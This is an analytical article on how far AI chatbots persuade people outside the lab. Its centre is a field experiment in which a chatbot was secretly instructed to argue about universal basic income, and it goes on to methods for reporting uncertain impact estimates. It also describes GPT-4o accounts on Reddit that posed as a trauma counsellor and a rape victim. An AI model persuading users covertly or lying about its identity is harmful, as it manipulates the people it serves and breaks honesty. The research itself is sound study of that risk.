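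### A chatbot with a hidden side

The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, so that people could use it in place of ChatGPT or Claude. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Participants first used the service for about four weeks and earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip or looking up economic data. In early August the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of the active users into three groups.

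For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. It brought up UBI briefly, and only when the topic fit naturally into the conversation. A control group of 1,106 used the same chatbot without the hidden instruction. The remaining 632 also used it without the instruction, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

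The researchers chose UBI to give the hidden persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (interval 0.000 to 0.069), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41). On a yes-or-no version of one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, the effects were 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) for hidden persuasion and 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) for the open conversation. About 81% of each group answered the final survey, so uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the gap.

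### The multiplied answer

Reach plays no part here, because every participant had the chatbot. Among those who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. An analyst who multiplied this by the effect of the open conversation would predict

0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 standard deviations

The measured effect was about a fifth of the predicted effect, with an interval from zero to 38% of the prediction. On the yes-or-no question, the predicted effect would be nearly 11 points, while the measured effect was 1 point.

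Part of the shortfall arises because persuasive effects fade. The open conversation ended moments before participants answered the questions, whereas some of the hidden arguments were weeks old. In an earlier test on the same platform, in July, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which covertly defended social media in one group and gave a balanced account in the other. The covert defence moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and three weeks later 0.10 remained, or about 60%. If the UBI arguments were typically about three weeks old, the prediction falls to 0.11, which is still three times the measured effect.

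A chain of estimates written before the experiment would have been much less accurate. Velez and colleagues had tested open conversations about UBI on Prolific, where the default model moved people by 0.56 standard deviations. They also expected nearly every participant in the hidden-persuasion group to encounter the topic.

| Inputs to the chain | Predicted effect (standard deviations) | Predicted ÷ measured |
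|---|---|---|
| Everyone exposed, effect from Prolific | 0.56 | 16 |
| Everyone exposed, effect of the open conversation in the same sample | 0.36 | 11 |
| Measured exposure, same effect | 0.18 | 5 |
| Measured exposure, same effect, 60% persistence | 0.11 | 3 |
| Measured directly | 0.034 | 1 |

The first two rows also bear on Chen and colleagues' worry that people on Prolific are unusually easy to persuade. A similar conversation moved registered voters only about two thirds as far. The comparison is loose because the voters had already answered questions about UBI for weeks, which may have made their answers more stable.

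The experiment gives a lab-to-field ratio for AI persuasion of about 0.19 with fading included, or about 0.3 after a rough correction for it. Neither ratio suits the cost estimate for the chatbot campaign. Applying 0.19 would cut Chen and colleagues' 57,000 votes to about 11,000, but their campaign recruits people for an open political conversation, which is much closer to the survey experiment than to a passing remark about UBI in a chat about household budgets.

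### The effect on people who heard the argument

Dividing the measured effect by the change in exposure gives the effect on people who heard the argument:

complier effect = effect of assignment / change in exposure = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

Velez and colleagues report an estimate of 0.068, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136. Compliers are the people who hear the argument only if they get the slanted chatbot.

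This division depends on two assumptions besides random assignment. The first, monotonicity, is that the hidden instruction never stopped anyone from hearing an argument that the ordinary chatbot would have given them. This is safe to assume here because fewer than 1% of the control group had such a conversation.

The exclusion restriction is less secure. It requires the hidden instruction to affect opinions only through conversations in which the chatbot argued the assigned side. But the chatbot sometimes mentioned UBI without clearly taking that side, and 60% of the group encountered a mention of some kind. If these vaguer mentions also moved people in the intended direction, their effect is wrongly counted as part of the effect on compliers and 0.068 is too high, whereas it is too low if they moved people the other way.

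The complier effect also combines the effects of all the persuasive conversations a person had. People who had any averaged 2.7 of them, so the effect of a single hidden argument was probably even smaller than 0.068. Compliers might be harder to persuade than other participants, but the difference would have to be very large to explain a fivefold gap.

### Where the effect was lost

Exposure was the first factor to fall short. With the instruction, the chatbot raised UBI in 23% to 30% of conversations simulated from real opening messages from earlier weeks, but in only 3.4% of live conversations. The earlier messages may have been unusually good openings because the paid tasks before the experiment included economic research. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's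 home screen, and exposure reached 60% by the end. They estimate that reaching this level without the additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

For most political issues, exposure would have been lower still. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04%. Participants in the hidden-persuasion group had about 65 conversations each over the eight weeks. Even if conversations on these topics were spread evenly, only about 18% of people would have had one about immigration and under 3% one about abortion.

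But low exposure explains only a factor of two. Most of the shortfall arose among people who did hear the argument, most likely because they heard so little of it. The hidden conversations contained a median of 54 words about UBI, compared with 212 in the open one. When the researchers paid people to discuss social media, a covert instruction had nearly half as large an effect as the open UBI conversation. This is only suggestive, because the issue and the comparison group were different, but it points to the brevity of the UBI discussion, rather than the secrecy, as the main weakness.

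*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) separates secrecy from brevity more directly, in a shopping experiment. When a chatbot promoted certain products after an open warning to users, 55.5% of participants chose one of them. When it was instructed to hide its intent, 40.7% did. Concealment evidently makes a chatbot less persuasive, but one that spends a whole conversation on the products can still sell them.

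Among participants who had an opening for a UBI conversation within a day of the final survey, the complier effect was 0.14, about two fifths of the open conversation's effect. For openings within a week, it was 0.09. Fading would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not randomly assign recent openings, and participants who had them may have been heavier users.

Fading can't be the whole explanation either, because the researchers also asked about UBI every week and found no detectable effect in any of the seven surveys. By week five, the group average would have shifted by about 0.07 if the exposed third had moved as far as people in the open conversation and kept 60% of the change. The weekly estimates had standard errors of 0.02 or less, so the researchers would very likely have detected a shift that large.

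Velez and colleagues also tested whether more exposure produced more persuasion. They replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion that person would give the chatbot. People in the top third of predictions later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third. But the persuasive effect did not grow with predicted openings. It changed by −0.003 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in the prediction (interval −0.045 to 0.038).

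This result is weaker evidence than it might seem. The average participant had 1.2 persuasive conversations and moved by 0.034, or about 0.03 per conversation. If every conversation worked equally well, the effect should have grown by only about 0.014 per standard deviation, which is well inside the interval. The test rules out extra conversations that each work as well as the open one, but it can't show whether small effects add up.

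The open conversation worked better against UBI (0.42) than for it (0.22), but the hidden persuasion worked better for UBI (0.057) than against it (0.022). The chatbot slipped in arguments for UBI more easily than arguments against, and often conceded the policy's benefits before criticising it. The difference between 0.057 and 0.022 could easily be due to chance. If it is real, the lab-to-field ratio may not cancel out when an analyst compares two messages.

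### What the experiment leaves open

The study covers one issue, and the researchers expect even smaller effects on polarised issues and in prominent elections. They paid people to keep chatting, which probably increased exposure. The participants were more Democratic and more politically engaged than other registered voters. They had also agreed to take part in a study that might show them persuasive information, so some may have been on their guard.

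Other features of the experiment could make its result underestimate what a determined company might achieve. The chatbot brought up UBI at most once per conversation, and the researchers changed only its instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade. A company could also slant many issues at once, or keep going for years. The researchers planned a second survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the effect was so small, so nobody knows whether the 0.034 effect lasted.

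The basic chain omits how users react to a chatbot that pushes harder. Even this restrained chatbot struck users as slightly more biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and more intent on persuading them (0.13), and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 each), though they did not send fewer messages during the eight weeks. The open conversation seemed far more biased, by 1.28 standard deviations. A company that makes its chatbot argue more forcefully could therefore lose users, in which case multiplying today's reach by the stronger chatbot's effect would overstate the result. Obvious pushing can also quickly draw press coverage, as it did in May 2025 when xAI's chatbot Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

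A small effect can still decide a close vote. Suppose a fifth of voters regularly use one company's chatbot, and a hidden instruction shifts 1% of them from one side of a ballot measure to the other. Support for the measure changes by 0.2 points and the gap between the sides changes by 0.4, which is more than Donald Trump's winning margin in Michigan in 2016. This calculation needs only the share of voters who use the chatbot and one measured effect, so it relies on far fewer guesses than the full chain does. But the interval around the measured 1-point effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the gap could change by anywhere from −0.6 to 1.5 points even if the share of users is exact.

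The experiment is therefore much better at excluding large effects than at measuring small ones. Its standard error is about half the estimate, and halving that error would take four times as many participants.

### Other tests outside the laboratory

A covert test on Reddit points the other way. Researchers from Zurich had GPT-4o post replies through anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of real users at changing people's minds. In OpenAI's test, paid raters had put the same model's written arguments at about the 78th percentile.

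The two figures measure different things, so they can't show that AI did better in ordinary life than in the laboratory. OpenAI's raters judged the quality of arguments, while the Reddit test counted changes of mind. The Reddit accounts also lied in ways that an ordinary laboratory study would not permit, such as by posing as a trauma counsellor or a rape victim. People on that forum have asked for counterarguments, so the test skips the step at which most political persuasion fails. A percentile among commenters also doesn't measure how far the average reader moved.

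Campaign text messages are closer to the chatbot campaign that Chen and colleagues costed. OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) quotes a partner at Vector Political, which runs such campaigns, as saying that 5–10% of people respond. He also says that 2.5 million texts led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1% of texts. Both can be true if each person received several texts, or if many replies were too short to count as conversations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied. The 1% and 1.7% rates are similar to the 0.9% who responded to the gift-card advert.

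None of these figures measures persuasion. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that use the technology to hear from voters and only sometimes to persuade them. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that an AI assistant texted voters for groups that favoured Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate in the 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court race. Taylor won easily, but the assistant's effect can't be estimated from her win without a randomly chosen group of voters who received no texts.

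Such a trial would have to be very large. If 1.7% of voters reply and a conversation moves them by 10 points, the average shift is 0.17 points before any of the effect fades. Reliably detecting a shift that small in a yes-or-no outcome would take nearly three million voters in a simple two-group trial. A firm that sends millions of texts could run one on turnout, which can be checked in public records. Votes are secret, so a trial of persuasion would also have to survey people.

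Trials of ordinary campaigning give some idea of what to expect. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* reports that texts raised turnout in the 2018 midterms by 0.25 percentage points. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes a trial with about 148,000 voters around Houston, chosen because a model predicted they would distrust election officials. Half received videos, texts, postcards and adverts about election safeguards for more than a month, but their trust in elections did not rise.

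### Measured ratios from another field

The best-known comparison between research findings and large-scale practice concerns nudges, which are small changes such as a simpler letter or a reminder. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared published academic trials with every trial by two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural research in government. Nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the published trials and 1.4 in the nudge units' trials. The ratio is 0.16, close to the 0.19 from the UBI experiment.

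The resemblance is probably a coincidence. The working-paper version of *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) excludes laboratory experiments and surveys about hypothetical choices from its academic sample. Both sides of the comparison are therefore trials of real behaviour, and 0.16 is a ratio between published and complete results.

They attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. A small trial reaches statistical significance only if its estimate happens to be large, so the published average is too high when most insignificant results go unpublished. Removing 70% of the 7.3-point gap would lower the published average to about 3.6 points and raise the ratio to about 0.4. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges. For example, the academics more often approached people in person, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails.

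For AI persuasion, 0.4 is the more relevant figure. The main chatbot experiments have thousands of participants and effects many times their standard errors, so selective publication can't have inflated their results nearly as much. Applying 0.16 to them would overcorrect for that inflation.

The ratio also depends on the unit. As a percentage of the control group's take-up, the effect was 33.4% for the published nudges and 8.0% for the nudge units, a ratio of 0.24. In log odds, which the working paper also reports, the effects were 0.50 and 0.27, a ratio of 0.54. The same trials can therefore give a ratio of one sixth or one half, so a borrowed ratio should at least be calculated in the same unit as the effect it multiplies.

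DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the nudge units' average effect. The median forecast was 4 points, nearly three times the actual effect, but the median among people who ran nudges for a living was 1.95. This mildly supports using expert judgement to estimate lab-to-field ratios, provided the experts have seen many field results, including disappointing ones, but few people have yet seen any such results for AI.

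### Three readings of the gap

The experiment supports Simon's view that attention is the hard part only if attention means more than being shown the argument. About half of the participants were shown the hidden argument, but a reader who gets 50 words on UBI while asking about something else spends very little time on it.

Tadepalli goes further and argues that laboratory persuasion does not carry over to the real world. Besides the low reply rate to campaign texts, he cites the 2026 midterms, when Republicans paid for about 90% of at least $187 million in AI-generated adverts. He reasons that Republicans should have beaten their polls if the adverts had worked, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He also notes that none of the five influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained a real audience.

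This evidence makes a shift of several points look unlikely, but it can't rule out the smaller effects that chained estimates usually predict. When polls miss by four points for other reasons, an effect of half a point can't be detected. Nothing in the laboratory results implies that an advert made with AI would persuade better than one made by people. The influence operations failed mainly because hardly anyone saw them, so their failure is weak evidence about how persuasive their content was.

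Tadepalli calls the laboratory "easy-mode persuasion", partly because people who volunteer for studies may not hold their views strongly. Weakly held views can't explain the gap in the UBI experiment, because participants in the open conversation and the hidden persuasion came from the same pool of volunteers. His other explanation is that participants in experiments give their full attention to long, information-dense conversations, and this fits the results much better.

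In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, rates the persuasive ability of mid-2026 AI systems between expert and peak human level in the laboratory, but between the median person and the median professional in the real world. The real-world rating covers a much wider set of skills, including maintaining long relationships and building movements. He bases it on the absence of visible effects and on how industries that depend on persuasion have adopted AI no faster than other office work. Slow adoption is indirect evidence, since firms may hold back for legal reasons or out of habit, but sales departments do have a strong incentive to notice if AI sells better than their staff.

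He is nevertheless more worried than Simon or Tadepalli, because he expects AI to become more persuasive than the best humans, possibly soon. He also argues that experiments may understate what current models can do, since ethics rules stop researchers from letting them lie and manipulate as a malicious user would. The UBI experiment can't settle that disagreement, because it measured a truthful-sounding aside from mid-2026 models. A companion that a user talks to for an hour every evening would have far more than 54 words to persuade them.

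## How to report an impact interval

Field experiments on AI persuasion are still rare, so most published figures for population impact will go on coming from multiplication. Readers can use such a figure only if they know what the analyst multiplied and how wrong the answer could be. A report that does the following gives them both:

1. Name the population, the outcome and the date. Chen and colleagues' 57,000 "votes" are really supporters of a tuition policy, and nobody looks for missing factors in a number that already has "votes" written on it.
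2. List every factor with its source, and mark it as measured, transferred or assumed. A measured factor comes from the setting that the estimate describes, a transferred one from a study of some other setting, and an assumed one from judgement. A confidence interval covers none of the error in an assumed factor and only part of the error in a transferred one.
3. Give the median and a 90% range, rounded to one significant figure, and draw the range on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances mean equal multiples. Rounding changes a number by a third at most, which hardly matters when the ends differ by a factor of 40. A 90% range is safer than a 95% range because the outermost few per cent depend mostly on the assumed shape of the tails.
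4. State what the calculation assumes about dependence between the factors' errors. Readers can't see this assumption in the result.
5. Say which factor contributes most of the width, so that critics know what to argue about and researchers know what to measure.
6. Name the factors left out, and say which way each would push the result. If they nearly all push the same way, readers can adjust the estimate in their heads even though nobody has numbers for them.

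For the chatbot campaign, the list of factors looks like this:

| Factor | Central value and 90% range | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 130 million adults | The campaign that the researchers imagined | Fixed by definition |
| Exposure | 0.9% (0.7% to 1.1%) | 73 of 8,253 people who saw a university's gift-card advert | Transferred |
| Conditional effect and persistence, combined | 5 points (2.5 to 7.5) | Five-week follow-up of paid participants on Prolific | Transferred |
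| Lab-to-field ratio | 14% (1.5% to 48%) | 12 experts' answers about a video advert | Assumed |

None of these factors counts as measured. Even the response rate comes from an advert that ran for two days in March 2025. The imagined campaign is nearly 16,000 times as large and would probably run out of the most willing people early on.

### The same result, written twice

Chen and colleagues did not write the following sentence, but anyone could produce it from their inputs:

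> A chatbot campaign aimed at 130 million Americans would win 57,494 votes (95% confidence interval 45,000 to 71,500).

A version that follows the standard is longer:

> If 130 million American adults saw an advert offering $1 to talk with a persuasive chatbot, about 7,000 more of them would support in-state tuition for illegal immigrants five weeks later (90% range 800 to 30,000). The range depends on the assumption that errors in the response rate, the lasting effect and the lab-to-field ratio are independent. About 90% of the uncertainty comes from the lab-to-field ratio, which is based on 12 experts' guesses about a video. Repeated conversations and newer models would probably raise the estimate, and a sponsor less trusted than a university would lower it.

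Most of the digits in 57,494 are noise, because the figure would have risen by nearly 800 if one more of the 8,253 people had typed a second message.

The confidence interval in the short version correctly captures sampling error in the response rate, but that error contributes only about 1% of the uncertainty in the simulation. The short version also uses an unstated lab-to-field ratio of 100%, so the two ranges don't overlap. Fewer than 2% of the simulated campaigns reach 45,000, which a reader would naturally take as the cautious end of the estimate.

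"Would win" reads as a forecast that somebody will run this campaign and that people will vote differently because of it. The longer version presents the campaign as a condition and reports the outcome the survey measured. Its range of 800 to 30,000 comes from the same simulation as the earlier 95% interval of 500 to 37,000.

The sentence about independence matters little in this case because one factor dominates the uncertainty. A correlation of 0.3 between errors in the effect and errors in the ratio would move the ends of the range by 10% to 20%. In a chain with four equally uncertain factors, the same correlation more than doubled the uncertainty, so a reader needs to know whether one factor dominates.

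The range belongs in the first sentence of the longer version, because an abstract has room only for that sentence and many people will read nothing else.

### Bounds that need few assumptions

A 90% range is suitable when readers can accept a probability distribution for every factor. Readers who think the 12 experts were guessing have no reason to accept a range of 800 to 30,000 based on their estimates.

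The economist Charles Manski has criticised this kind of dependence for years. In *Communicating uncertainty in policy analysis*, Manski (2019) writes that analysts routinely make exact predictions from limited data and unsupported assumptions, a habit he calls "incredible certitude". His typology in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* includes "wishful extrapolation". Chen and colleagues' assumption that a survey effect carries over to Facebook at full strength would be a fair example if they had not stated it openly.

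Manski proposes reporting bounds instead, much as probability bounds analysis does. He argues that bounds let readers see the trade-off between the strength of the assumptions and the strength of the findings.

Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, apply this approach to the persuasion rate, the share of people who would act because of a message among those who would not have acted without it. If the message puts nobody off, then

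persuasion rate = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

where a₁ is the share who would act if everyone received the message and a₀ is the share who would act if nobody did. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's formula, given earlier, is different because it divides by the difference in exposure between the treatment and control groups. Jun and Lee show that it doesn't generally give the persuasion rate of any actual group. It combines the effect on people whose exposure changed with the starting point of everybody, and the result can exceed 100%.

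They illustrate this with an experiment that gave randomly chosen people free subscriptions to *The Washington Post* before a 2005 election for governor. Among the 701 people in their analysis, 34.6% of those with a subscription voted for the Democrat, compared with 29.6% of the rest. The lowest possible persuasion rate is

(0.346 − 0.296) / (1 − 0.296) ≈ 7%

To find the highest possible persuasion rate, Jun and Lee make the most generous assumptions that the data allow. They assume that the 44% of people in the subscription group who still did not read a newspaper regularly would all have voted Democratic if they had read one, and that the regular readers in the control group who voted Democratic did so only because of what they read. The rate is then 63%. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's formula, in its usual approximate form, gives 110%.

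The bounds widen when researchers have less data. If the researchers had known how many people read a newspaper and how many voted Democratic, but not which people did both, the upper bound would have been 78%. With no data on reading, it would have been 100%. Jun and Lee also reanalysed a well-known study of Fox News and voting, and found that the persuasion rate for the whole population could be anywhere from 1% to 99%.

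The 5-point difference in votes between people with and without a subscription has only ordinary sampling error, because the researchers assigned the subscriptions at random. The persuasion rate is much harder to estimate because it includes people who would never open the newspaper. Analysts who want population impact should therefore use the effect of the offer itself, wherever a trial has measured it, instead of the persuasion rate.

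Bounds can also be tight. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, reanalysed surveys around 56 television debates in seven countries. They counted voters as settled if their stated voting intention matched their eventual vote. They assumed only that debates never make voters less settled, and that people interviewed closer to the election are at least as settled as those interviewed earlier. They did not assume that people interviewed before and after a debate were alike. Under these assumptions, a debate settles at most about 3% of the voters who would otherwise have been unsettled.

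The same reasoning would work for chatbots. Suppose that after a referendum, 46% of voters who discussed it with a chatbot supported the measure, compared with 40% of everyone else. If the people who chose to discuss it were at least as favourable to begin with as everyone else, the conversations raised their support by at most 6 points. If 10% of voters had such a conversation, the population impact is at most 0.6 points. This calculation doesn't need a laboratory experiment or a lab-to-field ratio. But if undecided or sceptical voters were the most likely to ask a chatbot, the assumption fails and the upper bound no longer holds. Setting the lower bound at zero also requires that the chatbot drove nobody away, and it could well have annoyed some users into opposing the measure.

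### Scenarios and break-even points

Scenarios work well for quantities that depend on someone's decision. A campaign that recruits on Prolific would win about 3,000 to 8,000 supporters from a pool of 110,000 people, assuming that paid conversations there work as they did in the experiment. If it recruited on Meta, it would win 800 to 30,000. A report shouldn't average these ranges, because the campaign's managers will choose one platform or the other. A company similarly chooses whether to slant its chatbot, and a report can describe the consequences of each option without estimating how likely it is. Readers tend to treat the middle of three scenarios as the forecast, so a report should give either two or four.

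When one factor is a guess and the decision has a threshold, the analyst can make a break-even statement about that factor, an approach that *Economic Evaluation of Environmental Health Interventions to Support Decision Making* calls threshold analysis. For the chatbot campaign,

ratio needed = supporters needed / (reach × exposure × lasting effect)

The denominator is 130 million × 0.00885 × 0.05, or about 57,500. A campaign that needs 20,000 supporters therefore needs a lab-to-field ratio of 20,000 / 57,500, or 35%. The table also shows the required ratio across the 90% range of the lasting effect.

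| Supporters needed | Ratio needed if 5 points last | If 7.5 points last | If 2.5 points last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 9% | 6% | 17% |
| 20,000 | 35% | 23% | 70% |
| 50,000 | 87% | 58% | 174% |
| 100,000 | 174% | 116% | 348% |

The median expert's 14% would be enough to win 5,000 supporters unless the lasting effect is near the bottom of its range. It is well below what 20,000 would require in every column of the table. To win 100,000, the chatbot would have to work better on people who came from Facebook than on people paid for their attention, even with the largest lasting effect shown.

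When two factors are unknown, the break-even point becomes a line of combinations. If the response rate is also a guess, the campaign wins 20,000 supporters whenever exposure multiplied by the ratio is at least 0.31%. An exposure of 3% with a ratio of about 10% would reach that threshold, as would an exposure of 0.9% with a ratio of 35%. With three or more unknowns, the statement becomes too complicated to be useful, and scenarios are clearer.

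### When a wide range settles a decision

A range of 800 to 30,000 supporters is too wide to help a campaign manager who needs to know whether to expect 2,000 or 20,000.

But an impact interval can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose an election agency would step in only if the campaign could win 100,000 supporters. Fewer than one in 1,000 simulated campaigns wins that many, and the break-even table supports the same conclusion without using the experts' answers. The agency can therefore leave the campaign alone and spend its money elsewhere.

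A threshold of 20,000, by contrast, lies inside the range. The simulation gives a 12% chance of exceeding it, so the agency has to weigh costs or pay for better evidence.

Food safety assessors face the same demand for a plain answer. According to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessment*, which explains the European Food Safety Authority's approach, decision-makers often want to hear that something is safe or not safe. Calling something safe implies an acceptable level of certainty. Once somebody defines that level, assessors can give an unqualified yes or no. An election agency could define "negligible" as at least a 95% chance of fewer than 100,000 supporters, and its analysts could then call this campaign negligible. The agency has to choose the definition before it sees the estimate, because anyone who has seen the range can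 always find a threshold that it misses.

### Whether readers distrust ranges

Analysts also worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce readers' trust. In experiments, numerical ranges seem to reduce trust only a little, and less than vague caveats do.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a statistic on unemployment, tigers or global warming. One group saw only the estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

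On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat. The drop with the range could have been due to chance. Trust in the people who wrote the report fell only with the verbal caveat, and a second experiment did not reproduce that fall.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. The range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. A second study with 2,309 people in the UK found similarly small effects for projections of future deaths, which resemble impact estimates more than current statistics do.

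Studies disagree about how communicating uncertainty affects trust. Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which giving a range for future COVID-19 deaths reduced people's trust in scientists generally. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information and Subsequent Treatment Decision Making?* reports that earlier studies often found no effect on trust, and mentions one in which discussing uncertainty made a source seem more honest to 66% of participants.

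The main gap in this evidence is that the ranges tested were much narrower than the one for the chatbot campaign. The unemployment range extended 5% either side of the estimate, and the ends of the COVID-19 range differed by a factor of about three, compared with nearly 40 for the chatbot campaign. Van der Bles and colleagues also doubled the width of the unemployment range and found no significant loss of trust, but they suspect that participants couldn't tell whether a range was wide without something to compare it with. A review, *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, concludes that people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones. Nobody appears to have tested a range that spans orders of magnitude, though an experiment with the two statements about the chatbot campaign would be cheap to run.

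Even if a very wide range reduces trust somewhat, it is better than a sentence like "this estimate is subject to considerable uncertainty". That sentence doesn't tell readers how large the uncertainty is, and it resembles the wording that reduced trust most in these experiments.

### What regulators and laboratories ask for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for AI companies to show they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter and make the most advanced models must assess four named risks, including harmful manipulation. The definition covers "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion or deception aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. It also appears in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security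 Chapter*.

The Code requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each risk. They may give the estimate as a probability distribution, a table of categories, or a single word such as "moderate", so the Code permits an impact interval but does not require one.

Other provisions of the Code come closer to the reporting standard. Companies must explain to the EU's AI Office their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use a model. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for errors in the assessment, and the Code lists the accuracy of similar past assessments as one factor to consider. It also suggests documenting how a test differs from real-world conditions, which for persuasion would mean discussing the lab-to-field ratio.

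The weak point is the rule for deciding what level of risk is acceptable. For the four named risks, companies must define risk levels by a model's capabilities, and may add estimates of harm. A company could therefore classify its model by the conditional effect in a forced-exposure experiment and never estimate how many users receive persuasion. This is odd for a risk whose definition mentions large populations, especially as companies could use their usage logs to estimate that number. The AI Office seems aware that usage data could help. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Office showed signatories how analysing usage after release could support their risk assessments.

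AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* noted that, when the Code appeared, no company's framework fully covered all four risks and Anthropic's did not address manipulation at all. OpenAI had rated its o1 model a "medium" persuasion risk in 2024. Chen and colleagues object that this rating relied mainly on how persuasive people thought the model's messages were, which rarely matches how far messages change people's minds. A better experiment would fix that problem, but a "medium" rating would still leave out exposure, persistence and the other steps between a message and a shift in the population.

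### Recording predictions and scoring them

The surest way to test an analyst's 90% ranges is to record them before the results arrive. Chen and colleagues preregistered both of their survey experiments, meaning they publicly filed their plans in advance. An analyst can preregister a chain of estimates in the same way, with a range for each factor and for the product.

The prediction should be for the number that a named trial will report, so the range has to allow for the trial's own sampling error. A standard score for a 90% range is

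score = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the result falls outside it

A lower score is better. The factor of 20 is 2 divided by 10%, the share of results that should fall outside the range, and it means analysts score best on average when they report the range they actually believe. Suppose three analysts had predicted the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion before Velez and colleagues measured it at 0.034 standard deviations.

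| Predicted 90% range | Width | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.20 | 20 × 0.066 = 1.32 | 1.52 |
| 0.01 to 0.30 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| −1.00 to 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

The analyst who confidently trusted the multiplied answer of about 0.18 does badly, but still better than the analyst who gave a range so wide that nothing could prove it wrong.

One result can't show whether an analyst's ranges are generally too narrow. Out of 20 independent predictions, well-calibrated 90% ranges should miss about two results, and there is a 4% chance that they miss five or more. Field trials of AI persuasion are so scarce that 20 of them could take years, but a single trial can test several parts of a chain. Velez and colleagues' experiment, for example, measured exposure as well as the final effect. Such results share a sample and a chatbot, so they provide less evidence than the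 same number of results from separate trials. Companies that signed the Code have a practical reason to start recording their predictions and the results, because otherwise they can't check their past accuracy when they set their safety margins.
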